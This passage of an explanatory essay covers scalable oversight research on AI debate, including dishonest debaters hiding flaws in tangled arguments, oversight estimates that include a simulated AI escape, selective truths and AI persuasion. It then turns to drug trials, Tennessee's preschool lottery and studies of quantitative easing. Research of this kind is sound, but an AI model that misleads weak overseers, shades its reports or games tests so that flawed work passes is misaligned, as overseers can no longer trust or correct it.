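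Their own experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. In the debate, two AI players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels, three each. The judge then sided with the honest player for 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. These results required the dishonest player to name its false digit at the start. When it could change its claim during the game, accuracy was 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The players could choose misleading pixels but couldn't falsify any, an advantage that a judge of ordinary arguments doesn't have.

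### Arguments too tangled to attack

In 2020 Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their colleagues reported on debates in which people argued about physics problems before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument in which nearly every step was true and neither side could find the false one. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but could only say there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a long, correct argument, so the judge has no good way to tell the two situations apart. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

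Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048 to show how an expert can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the flaw. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that its makers got by multiplying two secret primes. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose that Alice claims it is prime anyway. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so she picks some number X and splits her claim in two, saying that there is no factor between 2 and X and none between X and the square root. Her opponent, Bob, knows that one of these is false. But to say which one, he would have to know roughly where the smaller factor lies, and nobody has published a way to find it. If he could pick out the false half every time, about a thousand rounds of splitting would be enough to factor the number.

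A judge might reject Alice's argument here because she couldn't have done the search it requires. In the physics debates, the researchers found no similar reason to reject an argument. The theorem avoids the problem only by assuming Bob has unlimited computing power.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side can take exponentially many. These debates can also handle processes that involve chance, which the 2018 protocol couldn't do well. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For the software change, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

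The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues keeps the short debates but changes the players' jobs. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob gives a probability for each. Alice must then pick one of the probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. For RSA-2048, Bob could give each half of Alice's claim a 50% chance. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't show that he is wrong about either half, and her argument fails. On average, an honest Bob can beat a false argument this way with about as much computing as Alice uses.

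Some correct arguments also fail. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 steps, all of them true, but Bob gives each one a 99.9% chance. Alice may be unable to show that he should have said 100%. Those 0.1% doubts can add up to 100%, so the conclusion could be certainly false under Bob's figures. With ten steps, it would still have at least a 99% chance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest Alice only if she can find a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. They accept these false rejections to avoid false passes. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three of the researchers later found and fixed it.

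### Experiments with weak judges

Early experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge can ask questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested both with human judges, who had to answer questions about a long passage they couldn't read. Judges did better with debate. The researchers had assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time, and *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) attributes many of the judges' mistakes to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence.

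In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate between AI models also helped judges who couldn't read the passage, but helped less when the judges could read it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate had little or no effect in tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a weaker AI judge could see everything the debaters saw. So some of debate's early success came from debaters quoting text that was new to the judge.

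Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked what happens as debaters get further ahead of the judge. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating, a score based on which of two models' answers people prefer. People should prefer the answers of a model rated 400 points higher about 91% of the time. On questions designed to tempt people into common misconceptions, more able models were better judges but hardly better at winning debates, which sounds encouraging for a weak judge. On another set of questions, ability made little difference to either role.

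Engels and colleagues then used the fitted curves to estimate how well a weak model could oversee one 400 points stronger. Where it helped, they added a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next, and every step had to succeed. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 10.0% for a game in which one model hides a fault in a program and another looks for it, and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI. A debate judge chooses between two answers, so guessing would succeed 50% of the time, whereas random play would almost never win the other games. The estimate is rough because it comes from older models that researchers told to play the parts, but it suggests that a judge that far behind learns almost nothing from a debate.

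Results with more recent models are mixed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong AI model wrote a solution to a problem and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the debates, a critic using the same strong model also agreed or disagreed with the solution before the judge decided. The consultancies had no critic. No model had to defend an answer it believed was false, a requirement that had made the adviser in some earlier studies look worse than necessary. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, and the judge could always see the problem and the proposed solution.

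The last column of the table shows how many points debate added to the judge's macro-F1 score. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Task | Strong model (share it solves alone) | Judge (share it solves alone) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
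| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. The gains of −0.2 and +1.4 could easily be due to chance. In the three pairings where debate clearly helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. This would suit a veto holder who mainly wants to avoid approving wrong solutions.

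The judge's own skill at the tasks did not predict where debate would help. In the successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge became much less likely to check anything once the critic had spoken. These judges took the critic's objection as testimony and summarised it.

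Rebuttals made no measurable difference. One independent critique brought nearly all the benefit, although in theory the long exchange is what narrows a dispute to a single step. Because they had only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis. The hypothesis still suggests an easy test for a veto holder, which is to try a critic on proposals of known quality before relying on it.

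### One adviser and no opponent

Many veto holders have only one expert to ask. Even when they have two, a debate needs at least one of them to be truthful, and two copies of the same AI model may share whatever fault the veto holder worries about. Guan, Kalai and colleagues point out in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the available AI systems can be trusted.

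Zhang and colleagues propose that someone with a single adviser should ignore how convincing the explanation sounds and count only checks that have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the adviser answers. Any one check may have only a small chance of doing so, but each check the claim passes adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the total reaches a threshold set in advance. The person rejects the claim if it fails a check or if time runs out first.

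Matrix multiplication shows how well this can work. Suppose an adviser multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and hands over the product C. Recomputing C by the school method takes a billion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare this with C times r. That takes about three million multiplications. If C contains any error, the two results differ at least half the time. Twenty random lists would therefore miss a wrong product less than once in a million times, with about 6% of the multiplications. The adviser must hand over C before seeing the lists, or it could choose errors that they miss.

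Random checks work less well on ordinary claims. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser who wants to know whether an AI's schedule has conflicts and checks requirements at random. Suppose there are 200 requirements. If the schedule breaks 20 of them, 29 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it breaks only one, the organiser would need 598 random checks for the same chance of finding it, and would do better to check each of the 200 once.

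People also make mistakes while checking. If the organiser wrongly sees a conflict in 2% of checks, a perfect schedule will pass all 29 checks only 56% of the time. More checks reduce false passes but increase false rejections, and a tired organiser will make more errors of both kinds. Zhang and colleagues prove bounds on both errors, but anyone using their method has to know how often a false claim passes each check and how often the person gets the check wrong. They tested the procedure only with AI models in both roles. Answers that the checking model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

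Guan and colleagues' method relies on saving the state of an AI model. The checker asks the model a question, restores the saved state, and asks a different question. The model can't tailor its second answer to the first, because it doesn't remember giving it. This fails if the model can leave notes for itself somewhere else. The method also requires a result that would stay the same if a small share of the underlying judgments were wrong. A false result then needs many wrong judgments, so a small random sample will probably include one. In a test on artificial computations with up to 67 million calls to an image classifier, the checker typically made about 76 calls. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) instead have the source of each outside judgment, such as a laboratory, digitally sign it. The checker then has to trust whoever holds the signing key.

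### Persuasive debaters and selective truths

An AI system's skill at persuasion may also sway the people who listen to it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, before and after a text chat with an AI or a human who argued for it. The chats typically lasted about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the positions and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the humans did.

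The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. The debaters improved slightly, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to human speed and to messages of about 50 words, down from an average of 294. In another experiment, AI had more than three times the effect of professional canvassers on real donations to Save the Children.

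This research did not measure whether people ended up closer to the truth. The AI argued for whatever position the researchers assigned, and nobody in the conversation argued against it. If two equally persuasive AI systems debated each other, their persuasiveness might cancel out. But if a human expert debates an AI system, the AI will probably have an advantage unrelated to being right, so a strict word limit for both sides seems a sensible precaution for the veto holder. Irving and colleagues also wanted short statements, because they thought a single short sentence was unlikely to manipulate a judge.

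A debate can also end in the right verdict and still mislead the judge on a side issue. Suppose two AI systems debate whether a bridge design is safe, and it is. The winner could make its case with true statements about the steel or about how much worse a rival firm's bridges have done. The judge approves the design either way, but in the second case may also turn down the rival's next bid. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show mathematically how this can happen when one side reports a long series of probabilities. The rules have to tolerate small errors, so the debater can shade each figure slightly without losing. Each figure conveys very little about the side issue, but the total conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking for errors that persist in one direction across rounds reduces the problem. The result is theoretical,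 and Holland and colleagues didn't test how much such shading would influence a person.

### Questions with an answer key

Researchers could score the judges in the accuracy experiments because they already had the answers. The digits had labels, the questions about passages had answer keys, the programs had tests, and each puzzle had one correct grid. The ten policy positions in the persuasion study had no answer key, so Hackenburg and colleagues could measure only how far people's views moved.

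Arguments about a policy often end at a claim that nobody can check. Irving and colleagues observe that debating whether a coin landed heads is pointless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Similarly, two experts who disagree about a policy's effect in ten years may both reason well from the available facts, and the judge still can't check which prediction is right. Policy arguments also tend to combine many pieces of weak evidence, while a debate of this kind follows one line of argument. Exposing a flaw in one of twenty studies doesn't show that the other nineteen are wrong.

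A debate could still reveal that a cost estimate left out maintenance, or that a study found the opposite of what the proposer claimed, because the judge can look these up. But debate helped weak judges only when the critic was better than the judge at telling good proposals from bad ones. Measuring whether the critic is better requires a set of proposals already known to be good or bad, and nobody has one for most large policies.

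## Trials of a medicine and of a preschool programme

A drug regulator starts in much the same position as the judge of a policy debate. When a company proposes a new medicine, nobody can look up whether it works, and the regulator's staff could not have invented it. US law therefore makes the company produce the evidence. From 1938, a company had to show only that a new drug was safe. In 1962, Congress also required it to show that the drug works, through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts.

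The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges that evidence. Its draft guide for companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), lists what can make a useless drug look good. An illness may improve by itself, patients may feel better because they expect to, and doctors may see the improvement they hope for. A trial therefore needs a comparison group.

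### How chance supplies the counterfactual

Suppose an illness has a mild form, from which 80% of patients recover within a month, and a severe form, from which 20% do. The two forms are equally common. A company offers a drug that has no effect, and half the patients take it. If doctors tend to give it to stronger patients, 70% of those who take it might have the mild form, against 30% of those who don't. Then 62% of patients who take the drug recover, compared with 38% of those who don't, so the useless drug appears to raise the recovery rate by 24 percentage points.

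The stimulus in the forecasting example was misleading in the same way, because the government tended to choose it when the economy was weak. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug. About half of each group then has the mild form, and the groups will also be similar in age, diet, genes and traits nobody thought to measure. The comparison group's recovery rate is therefore a good estimate of the rate the treated group would have had without the drug.

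The groups can still differ by luck. With 500 patients in each group and a drug that does nothing, the recovery rates will be within about 6 percentage points of each other 95% of the time. With 50 in each group, that margin grows to almost 20 points. A trial needs about 2,100 patients per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a real improvement from 50% to 55%, so confirming a small benefit takes a large trial.

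Randomisation doesn't protect against every bias that can arise afterwards. Many patients may drop out, and those who leave one group may be sicker than those who leave the other. Companies also try to keep patients and doctors from knowing who is getting the drug, but side effects can reveal it. The FDA's guide warns about this when a trial's main result is how far patients can walk in six minutes, which depends partly on how hard they try.

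### One trial or two

The company that wants approval usually pays for the trials. A single pivotal trial, one meant to support approval, can cost $30 million to $150 million, according to two FDA leaders quoted in European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*. The veto holder can review the results for far less, but the proposer also designs the trial and collects the data. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that industry sponsored a growing share of them.

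The FDA guards against chance findings partly by expecting companies to name the main outcome and the method of analysis in advance. If a company measures 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless drug, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking like a benefit, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent benefit. Similarly, an AI agent that keeps rewriting a program until the tests pass has more chances to pass them with a faulty program.

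Another protection is a second trial. The FDA historically read the 1962 law as requiring two trials, until Congress explicitly allowed it in 1997 to accept one trial plus other confirmatory evidence. Suppose that one in ten drugs at this stage works, that a trial detects 90% of those that do, and that a useless drug has the usual 2.5% chance of passing. Of 1,000 drugs, 90 good ones and about 22 useless ones pass a single trial, so a fifth of the drugs that pass are useless. If drugs must pass two independent trials, 81 good ones pass and, on average, less than one useless one does. However, the second trial rejects nine more good drugs, and every drug that passes the first trial has to go through it.

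A single trial with a much stricter threshold could exclude useless drugs just as well, but it would need nearly twice as many patients to keep its 90% chance of detecting a good one. It also wouldn't reveal a problem specific to that trial, such as an unusual group of patients.

In February 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced in *The New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default. They argued that two badly designed trials can give false assurance. This is true, because repeating a trial with a poor comparison group repeats the mistake. A critic, Deva Puranam, replied that the policy "creates space for outlier results to be mistaken for genuine breakthroughs". The results for the 22 useless drugs in the example are outliers of this kind.

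The announcement changed less than it seemed to. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reported that 66% of the new drugs that the FDA's main drug centre approved in 2024 already relied on one trial. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that the important change was that under the new default the FDA would have to say why it wanted another trial, whereas previously a company had to argue that one was enough.

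Makary and Prasad then left the agency, and the draft guide of June 2026 doesn't set a default, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* (2026). Under the draft, a company with one trial would generally need either strong evidence from elsewhere, such as a trial of the same drug in a closely related disease, or a "highly persuasive" result on an outcome such as survival. The draft also says that the usual 2.5% threshold may be too lenient when there was little reason beforehand to expect the drug to work. In the example, if half of the drugs worked instead of a tenth, fewer than 3% of those that passed one trial would be useless.

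Some diseases have too few patients for a randomised trial. In February 2026 the FDA published a draft framework for treatments tailored to individual patients with such diseases. The framework relies more on evidence of how the treatment works in the body but, according to JD Supra's *New Frontier* (2026), leaves the legal standard unchanged.

### Approval on a stand-in measure

Trials that measure survival can take years, and during the AIDS crisis many patients died before new drugs reached them. In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious diseases with few existing treatments. Under it, a company can sell a drug after showing an effect on a stand-in measure, such as the size of a tumour, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or better.

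A stand-in measure can go up and down with the outcome and still be misleading, as a trial of heart drugs showed. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. In a randomised trial called CAST, the drugs suppressed the beats, but more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on a placebo. By contrast, trials have provided enough evidence about LDL cholesterol that the FDA accepts lower levels as grounds for ordinary approval of a drug.

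Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, credit the pathway with early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, a treatment for a form of leukaemia. The drug company Merck says the pathway brought its cancer drug Keytruda to patients about three years sooner. Kaltenboeck and colleagues also cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each.

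*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 63% (about 29) had regular approval, but only 43% (about 20) had been shown in a confirmatory trial to help patients live longer or have a better quality of life, according to an AACR (2024) report from the cancer research meeting where Liu presented the study. At least nine drugs therefore had regular approval without such evidence. The FDA granted one drug regular approval even though its confirmatory trial was negative.

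A drug that hasn't shown a benefit may still have one. Seven of the confirmatory trials were still running, according to OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer*. Without those drugs, the share that showed a benefit rises from 43% to about half. In slow-growing cancers, later treatments can also blur a drug's effect on survival, although a trial could still measure quality of life. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that patients on most of the drugs studied did better than patients on existing treatments. But most of these researchers work for Genentech, a cancer drug maker, and they used records of ordinary care, where doctors choose who gets which drug.

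Approval also makes the confirmatory trial harder to run. The company is already earning money from the drug, and patients who can get it from their doctor have little reason to join a trial that may assign them to something else. In 2022 government inspectors found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed their original completion dates. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that, among 102 uses of cancer drugs that eventually got regular approval, the most beneficial tended to get it soonest. A late trial is therefore a warning sign, though it doesn't show that a particular drug is useless.

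In late 2022 Congress gave the FDA faster ways to withdraw these drugs and the power to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval. According to RAPS's *Accelerated approval*, the agency proposed in January 2025 to count a trial as under way if it has a realistic completion date, has started enrolling patients, and is likely to finish on time given the company's progress and plans. The FDA had also proposed in December 2024 that labels describe the remaining uncertainty about a drug's benefits. That guidance was still a draft in May 2026, according to Clinical Leader (2026).

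These rules leave a large gap, because regular approval doesn't carry the same duty to run a confirmatory trial. Over the past two decades, most approvals of cancer drugs for adults were regular approvals for additional uses that relied on stand-in measures, according to a *JAMA* study described in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*.

### Aducanumab

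Biogen's drug aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two large trials to test whether the drug slowed mental decline, and stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. After including later data, the company reported that a high dose had slowed decline in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favourable trial could count as primary evidence that the drug works. Ten said no and one was uncertain.

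The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, using accelerated approval with amyloid removal as the stand-in measure. Three of the advisers resigned. Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for the drug. Kaltenboeck and colleagues recount that an investigation by two committees of the House of Representatives raised the possibility that the agency had used accelerated approval to get around the lack of evidence for full approval.

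Approving a drug on a stand-in measure makes sense while the real outcome is unknown. Here the FDA already had two trials that measured patients' decline directly, and their results conflicted. The agency turned to amyloid, replacing a specification that the drug had not clearly met with an easier one. Biogen abandoned the drug in January 2024 without completing a confirmatory trial. The stand-in measure may have had some value, since lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, slowed decline slightly in a later trial of about 1,800 people, but that result doesn't show that aducanumab worked.

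### Tennessee's preschool lottery

Governments can test public programmes in the same way if some people get the programme and others don't. In 2005 Tennessee extended its free preschool for four-year-olds from low-income families to the whole state. Some sites had more applicants than places and filled the places by drawing lots, which was fair and also created a randomised trial.

Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior*, studied 2,990 children who applied to start in 2009 or 2010. Lotteries at 79 sites decided which children were offered a place and which went on a waiting list. Some families turned down a place and some on the waiting list got one later, so the researchers first compared the groups as the lotteries had assigned them, then used the lotteries to estimate the effect of attending. The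 table compares children who attended with similar children who didn't.

| Time of measurement | Result for children who attended |
|---|---|
| End of the preschool year | Higher test scores, especially in literacy |
| End of kindergarten, a year later | Most of the gains gone |
| Third grade, aged about 9 | Lower scores, clearly so in mathematics and science |
| Sixth grade, aged about 12 | Lower scores in reading, mathematics and science, by wider margins |

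By sixth grade, 11.7% of the children who had attended the preschool programme were receiving special education, compared with 8.4% of the others. The programme children had also broken school rules more often and had slightly worse school attendance. They were no more or less likely to have repeated a year.

A legislator who had to decide after the first year would have had good reason to approve the programme. The effects were largest where the state wanted them to be, among children who started with low scores or whose first language wasn't English. A separate analysis found that Tennessee's early gains compared well with those of more than a dozen other states. Nothing was obviously wrong with the tests, but the legislature wanted better results in later grades, and the early scores suggested a benefit when the later effect was negative.

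Durkin and colleagues suggest that preschools concentrate on skills that can be fully mastered, such as knowing the 26 letters of the alphabet, which other children soon pick up in kindergarten. Vocabulary and reasoning matter more later on and are harder to teach. This would explain why the gains faded, but not why the children who attended fell behind. As for behaviour, the researchers suggest that a class of 20 four-year-olds needs so much control by adults that the children get less practice at controlling themselves. They acknowledge that these explanations are speculative.

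Most evaluations of state preschools could not have found the reversal. Researchers usually compare children who have just finished the programme with slightly younger ones who are about to start, because the birthday cutoff separates them almost at random. These studies nearly always find gains. But the younger children then attend the programme too, so no comparison group is left by the end of kindergarten. A state that gave every child a place would also lose its lottery, and a central bank has no lottery because it sets one policy for a whole economy.

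By the time the sixth-grade results came out in January 2022, more than 200,000 children had attended since the first lottery, at about 18,000 a year. The legislature had already responded to earlier disappointing results with a 2016 law that tied grants to quality, according to Vanderbilt University's *Latest pre-K program findings renew questions* (2022). The legislature kept the programme, which had become part of the school system long before anyone knew how it would affect the children in later years.

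### Objections to the Tennessee study

*Impact of Pre-K Programs on Academic Outcomes*, a study of preschools in Louisiana, notes that nobody has offered definitive evidence for the suggestion that Tennessee's programme was bad. The programme met nine of the ten standards that a national research institute recommended at the time, including a qualified teacher in every class. Those standards may miss what makes a preschool good, but the same doubt would apply to other states that met them.

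The schools children attend after preschool may matter too. Attending preschool did raise third-grade scores for the 12% of children who went on to better schools with better teachers. But this subgroup is small, and the lottery didn't decide which schools children went to next.

The data also have weaknesses. The early gains come from 1,076 children whose parents had consented to extra testing, and only 24% of parents consented in the first year. The sixth-grade results come from state records for the whole sample, so the unfavourable results rest on broader data than the favourable ones. The researchers did not register their plan of analysis in advance, as a drug company would have to, so they had more freedom to choose what to report. But the sixth-grade scores were lower in all three subjects.

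The evidence for some of the other harms looks weaker. When Durkin and colleagues filled in missing data with estimates, the differences in special education and serious disciplinary offences shrank and were no longer statistically significant, while the differences in test scores hardly changed. Preschool also gives staff an extra year to notice that a child needs special education, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that preschool harmed the children.

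About a third of the children who didn't attend went to some other preschool, judging by interviews with parents in the smaller group. The study therefore measures the state programme against what families would otherwise have done, rather than against no preschool, which is the right comparison for a legislature deciding whether to fund it.

### What other preschool studies found

In Boston, researchers compared children who got a place at their first-choice preschool with those who didn't, and found no difference in third-grade scores. But 72% of the second group went to another of the city's preschools, so the two groups had similar experiences. A randomised study of Head Start, the federal preschool programme, found early gains in literacy and language that disappeared by the end of kindergarten. Early gains often fade, but Tennessee's is the only randomised study in which Durkin and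 colleagues report a later reversal.

Evidence from North Carolina points the other way. Teachers College, Columbia University's *New research finds North Carolina's pre-K investments have lasting benefits* reports that researchers linked the state's preschool spending to the later results of more than a million students and found benefits that lasted to the end of elementary school. The sample is much larger than Tennessee's, but counties were not chosen at random to get more money. If the counties that expanded preschool fastest were also improving their schools in other ways, the comparison would overstate preschool's effect by including those gains. The Tennessee lottery therefore deserves more weight on cause and effect, at least for programmes like Tennessee's.

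Sixth-grade scores are also a stand-in for how children fare as adults. The Perry Preschool and Abecedarian projects, two small and intensive programmes from the 1960s and 1970s, led to better jobs and more education in adulthood. A study of siblings born between 1976 and 1986 found that those who had attended Head Start did better as adults, although their test-score advantage had faded. Other researchers followed the same families for longer and found smaller adult benefits, and mostly negative effects for more recent children. The children in the first Tennessee lottery had all turned 21 by October 2026, so researchers could soon compare their jobs and earnings, more than twenty years after the state expanded the programme.

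## A central bank's bond purchases

A central bank's bond purchases change conditions for everyone in the economy at once, so there is no untreated group for comparison, as there was with Tennessee's preschools.

Central banks mainly influence the economy through a very short-term interest rate. After the financial crisis of 2008, several had cut that rate almost to zero and still wanted to encourage spending, so they turned to quantitative easing (QE). In QE, a central bank creates money and uses it to buy large amounts of bonds, mostly government bonds, to lower long-term interest rates. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), the European Central Bank and the Bank of England all announced large new purchases.

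### From bond prices to the price of bread

Suppose a government bond pays $3 a year for ten years and then repays $100. An investor who buys it for $100 earns 3% a year, which is the bond's yield. If the central bank's purchases push the price up to $109, the next buyer gets the same payments, so the yield falls to about 2%. Lenders use government bond yields as a guide when they set interest rates on mortgages and company loans, so those rates should fall too. Households and firms should then borrow and spend more, which raises output. Stronger demand should also make prices rise faster, which a central bank wants when inflation is too low.

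The first step is easy to observe. On 18 March 2009 the Fed announced that it would buy up to $300 billion of long-term government bonds, and the yield on ten-year bonds fell by about half a percentage point that day. Little else is likely to have changed in a few hours, so the yield just before the announcement is a good estimate of what it would have been without the news.

Even this measurement is imperfect. If a programme lowers yields by 0.5 percentage points and traders already thought it 80% likely, yields will have fallen by 0.4 points beforehand and will fall by only 0.1 on the day. The fall may also fade over the following weeks. And an announcement can persuade investors that the central bank expects a weak economy, which lowers yields for a reason other than the purchases.

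Output and prices respond over months or years, so researchers can't use the day before as the comparison. Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021), in *Fifty shades of QE*, define the effect on output as (Y − Ŷ)/Ŷ, where Y is actual output and Ŷ is the counterfactual, output without QE. If actual output is 102 and the estimated counterfactual is 100, the estimated effect is 2%. Raising the counterfactual to 101 halves the effect to about 1%.

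Researchers get Ŷ from models. Some use simulated economies, where households and firms respond to interest rates by rules the researcher chooses. Others use statistical models that learn from past data how yields, output and prices tend to move together. Central banks buy bonds when the economy is in trouble, so the data alone could make QE look harmful, much as the stimulus did in the forecasting example. The researcher has to make an assumption, often about which affects the other first, to separate the policy's effects from the trouble that prompted it.

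### Studies by central bankers and by academics

A legislator who can't build such a model has to rely on people who can, and many of them work for the institution whose policy they are judging. Fabo and colleagues looked for every study released before July 2018 that estimated the effect of QE or similar programmes on output or inflation in the United States, the United Kingdom or the euro area. They found 54, by 116 authors. On average, the studies estimated that a programme raised output by 1.57% and the price level by 1.42% at the peak. About 40% of the peak effect had faded by the end of the period studied.

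Central bankers reported larger effects than academics. After adjusting for the country and the authors' experience, papers written entirely by central bankers reported a peak effect on output about 0.72 percentage points larger than papers with no central bankers among their authors. For prices, the gap was 1.28 points. Every central bank paper that assessed statistical significance found a significant effect on output, but only half of the academic papers did. Central bankers also used more positive adjectives in their summaries. They were more likely than academics to use simulated economies rather than statistical models, but the gap in reported effects remained when Fabo and colleagues allowed for the choice of model and when they looked only at published papers.

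One explanation they consider is that central bank economists worry about their careers. They tracked the economists' later jobs on a six-step scale and found that an estimate one standard deviation larger was associated with rising about half a step further. At the German Bundesbank, whose leaders had publicly opposed QE, researchers reported smaller effects on output than academics did, although this evidence is statistically weak. In a survey of 24 central banks, 38% said that managers always review research papers before release.

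A more innocent explanation is that people who believe policy works may be more likely to take jobs at central banks, and then to favour evidence that agrees with them. Fabo and colleagues have no direct evidence for this. They also found no sign that researchers were more optimistic about their own bank's programme than about another's, but this test was weak because few papers covered more than one country. Academics also have an incentive to find that QE works, because journals prefer to publish significant results. This makes it more striking that half of the academics' papers found no significant effect on output.

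Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, argued that a few unusually large estimates had produced the gap. Both had worked at the Bank of England, and their own studies were among the 54. Fabo and colleagues had used ordinary regression, which minimises the sum of squared errors, so a study ten units from the fitted line counts a hundred times as much as a study one unit away. Weale and Wieladek repeated the analysis with median regression, which adds up the errors without squaring them. For a programme worth 1% of a country's GDP, the gap in the peak effect on output shrank from 0.152 percentage points to 0.041, and with another method designed to resist outliers it was almost exactly zero. Neither of these smaller estimates was statistically significant. The findings about tone and promotions held up.

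In a reply with the same main title, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2023) compared analysts who ignore outliers to a seismologist who ignores major earthquakes. The studies with the largest estimates had appeared in respectable journals, and central bankers cited several of them in speeches. One, by Fed economists, estimated that QE had lowered ten-year yields by 1.2 percentage points in 2013, cutting unemployment by about 1.25 points and adding about 0.5 points to inflation, according to a *Financial Times* article quoted in the reply. Fabo and colleagues also found that the gap was positive across the range of estimates, from 0.77 points near the bottom to 1.87 near the top, but mostly not statistically significant.

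The comparison with earthquakes doesn't settle much, because an earthquake is a real event and a large estimate may just be a mistake. Frequent citation by central bankers doesn't show that a study is accurate either, since they might prefer to cite studies that make their policies look good. Weale and Wieladek argue more convincingly that a typical central bank study may be no rosier than a typical academic one. But the studies that legislators hear about, in speeches and newspapers, aren't typical, and many of them give large estimates.

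### Seventy-three teams and one question

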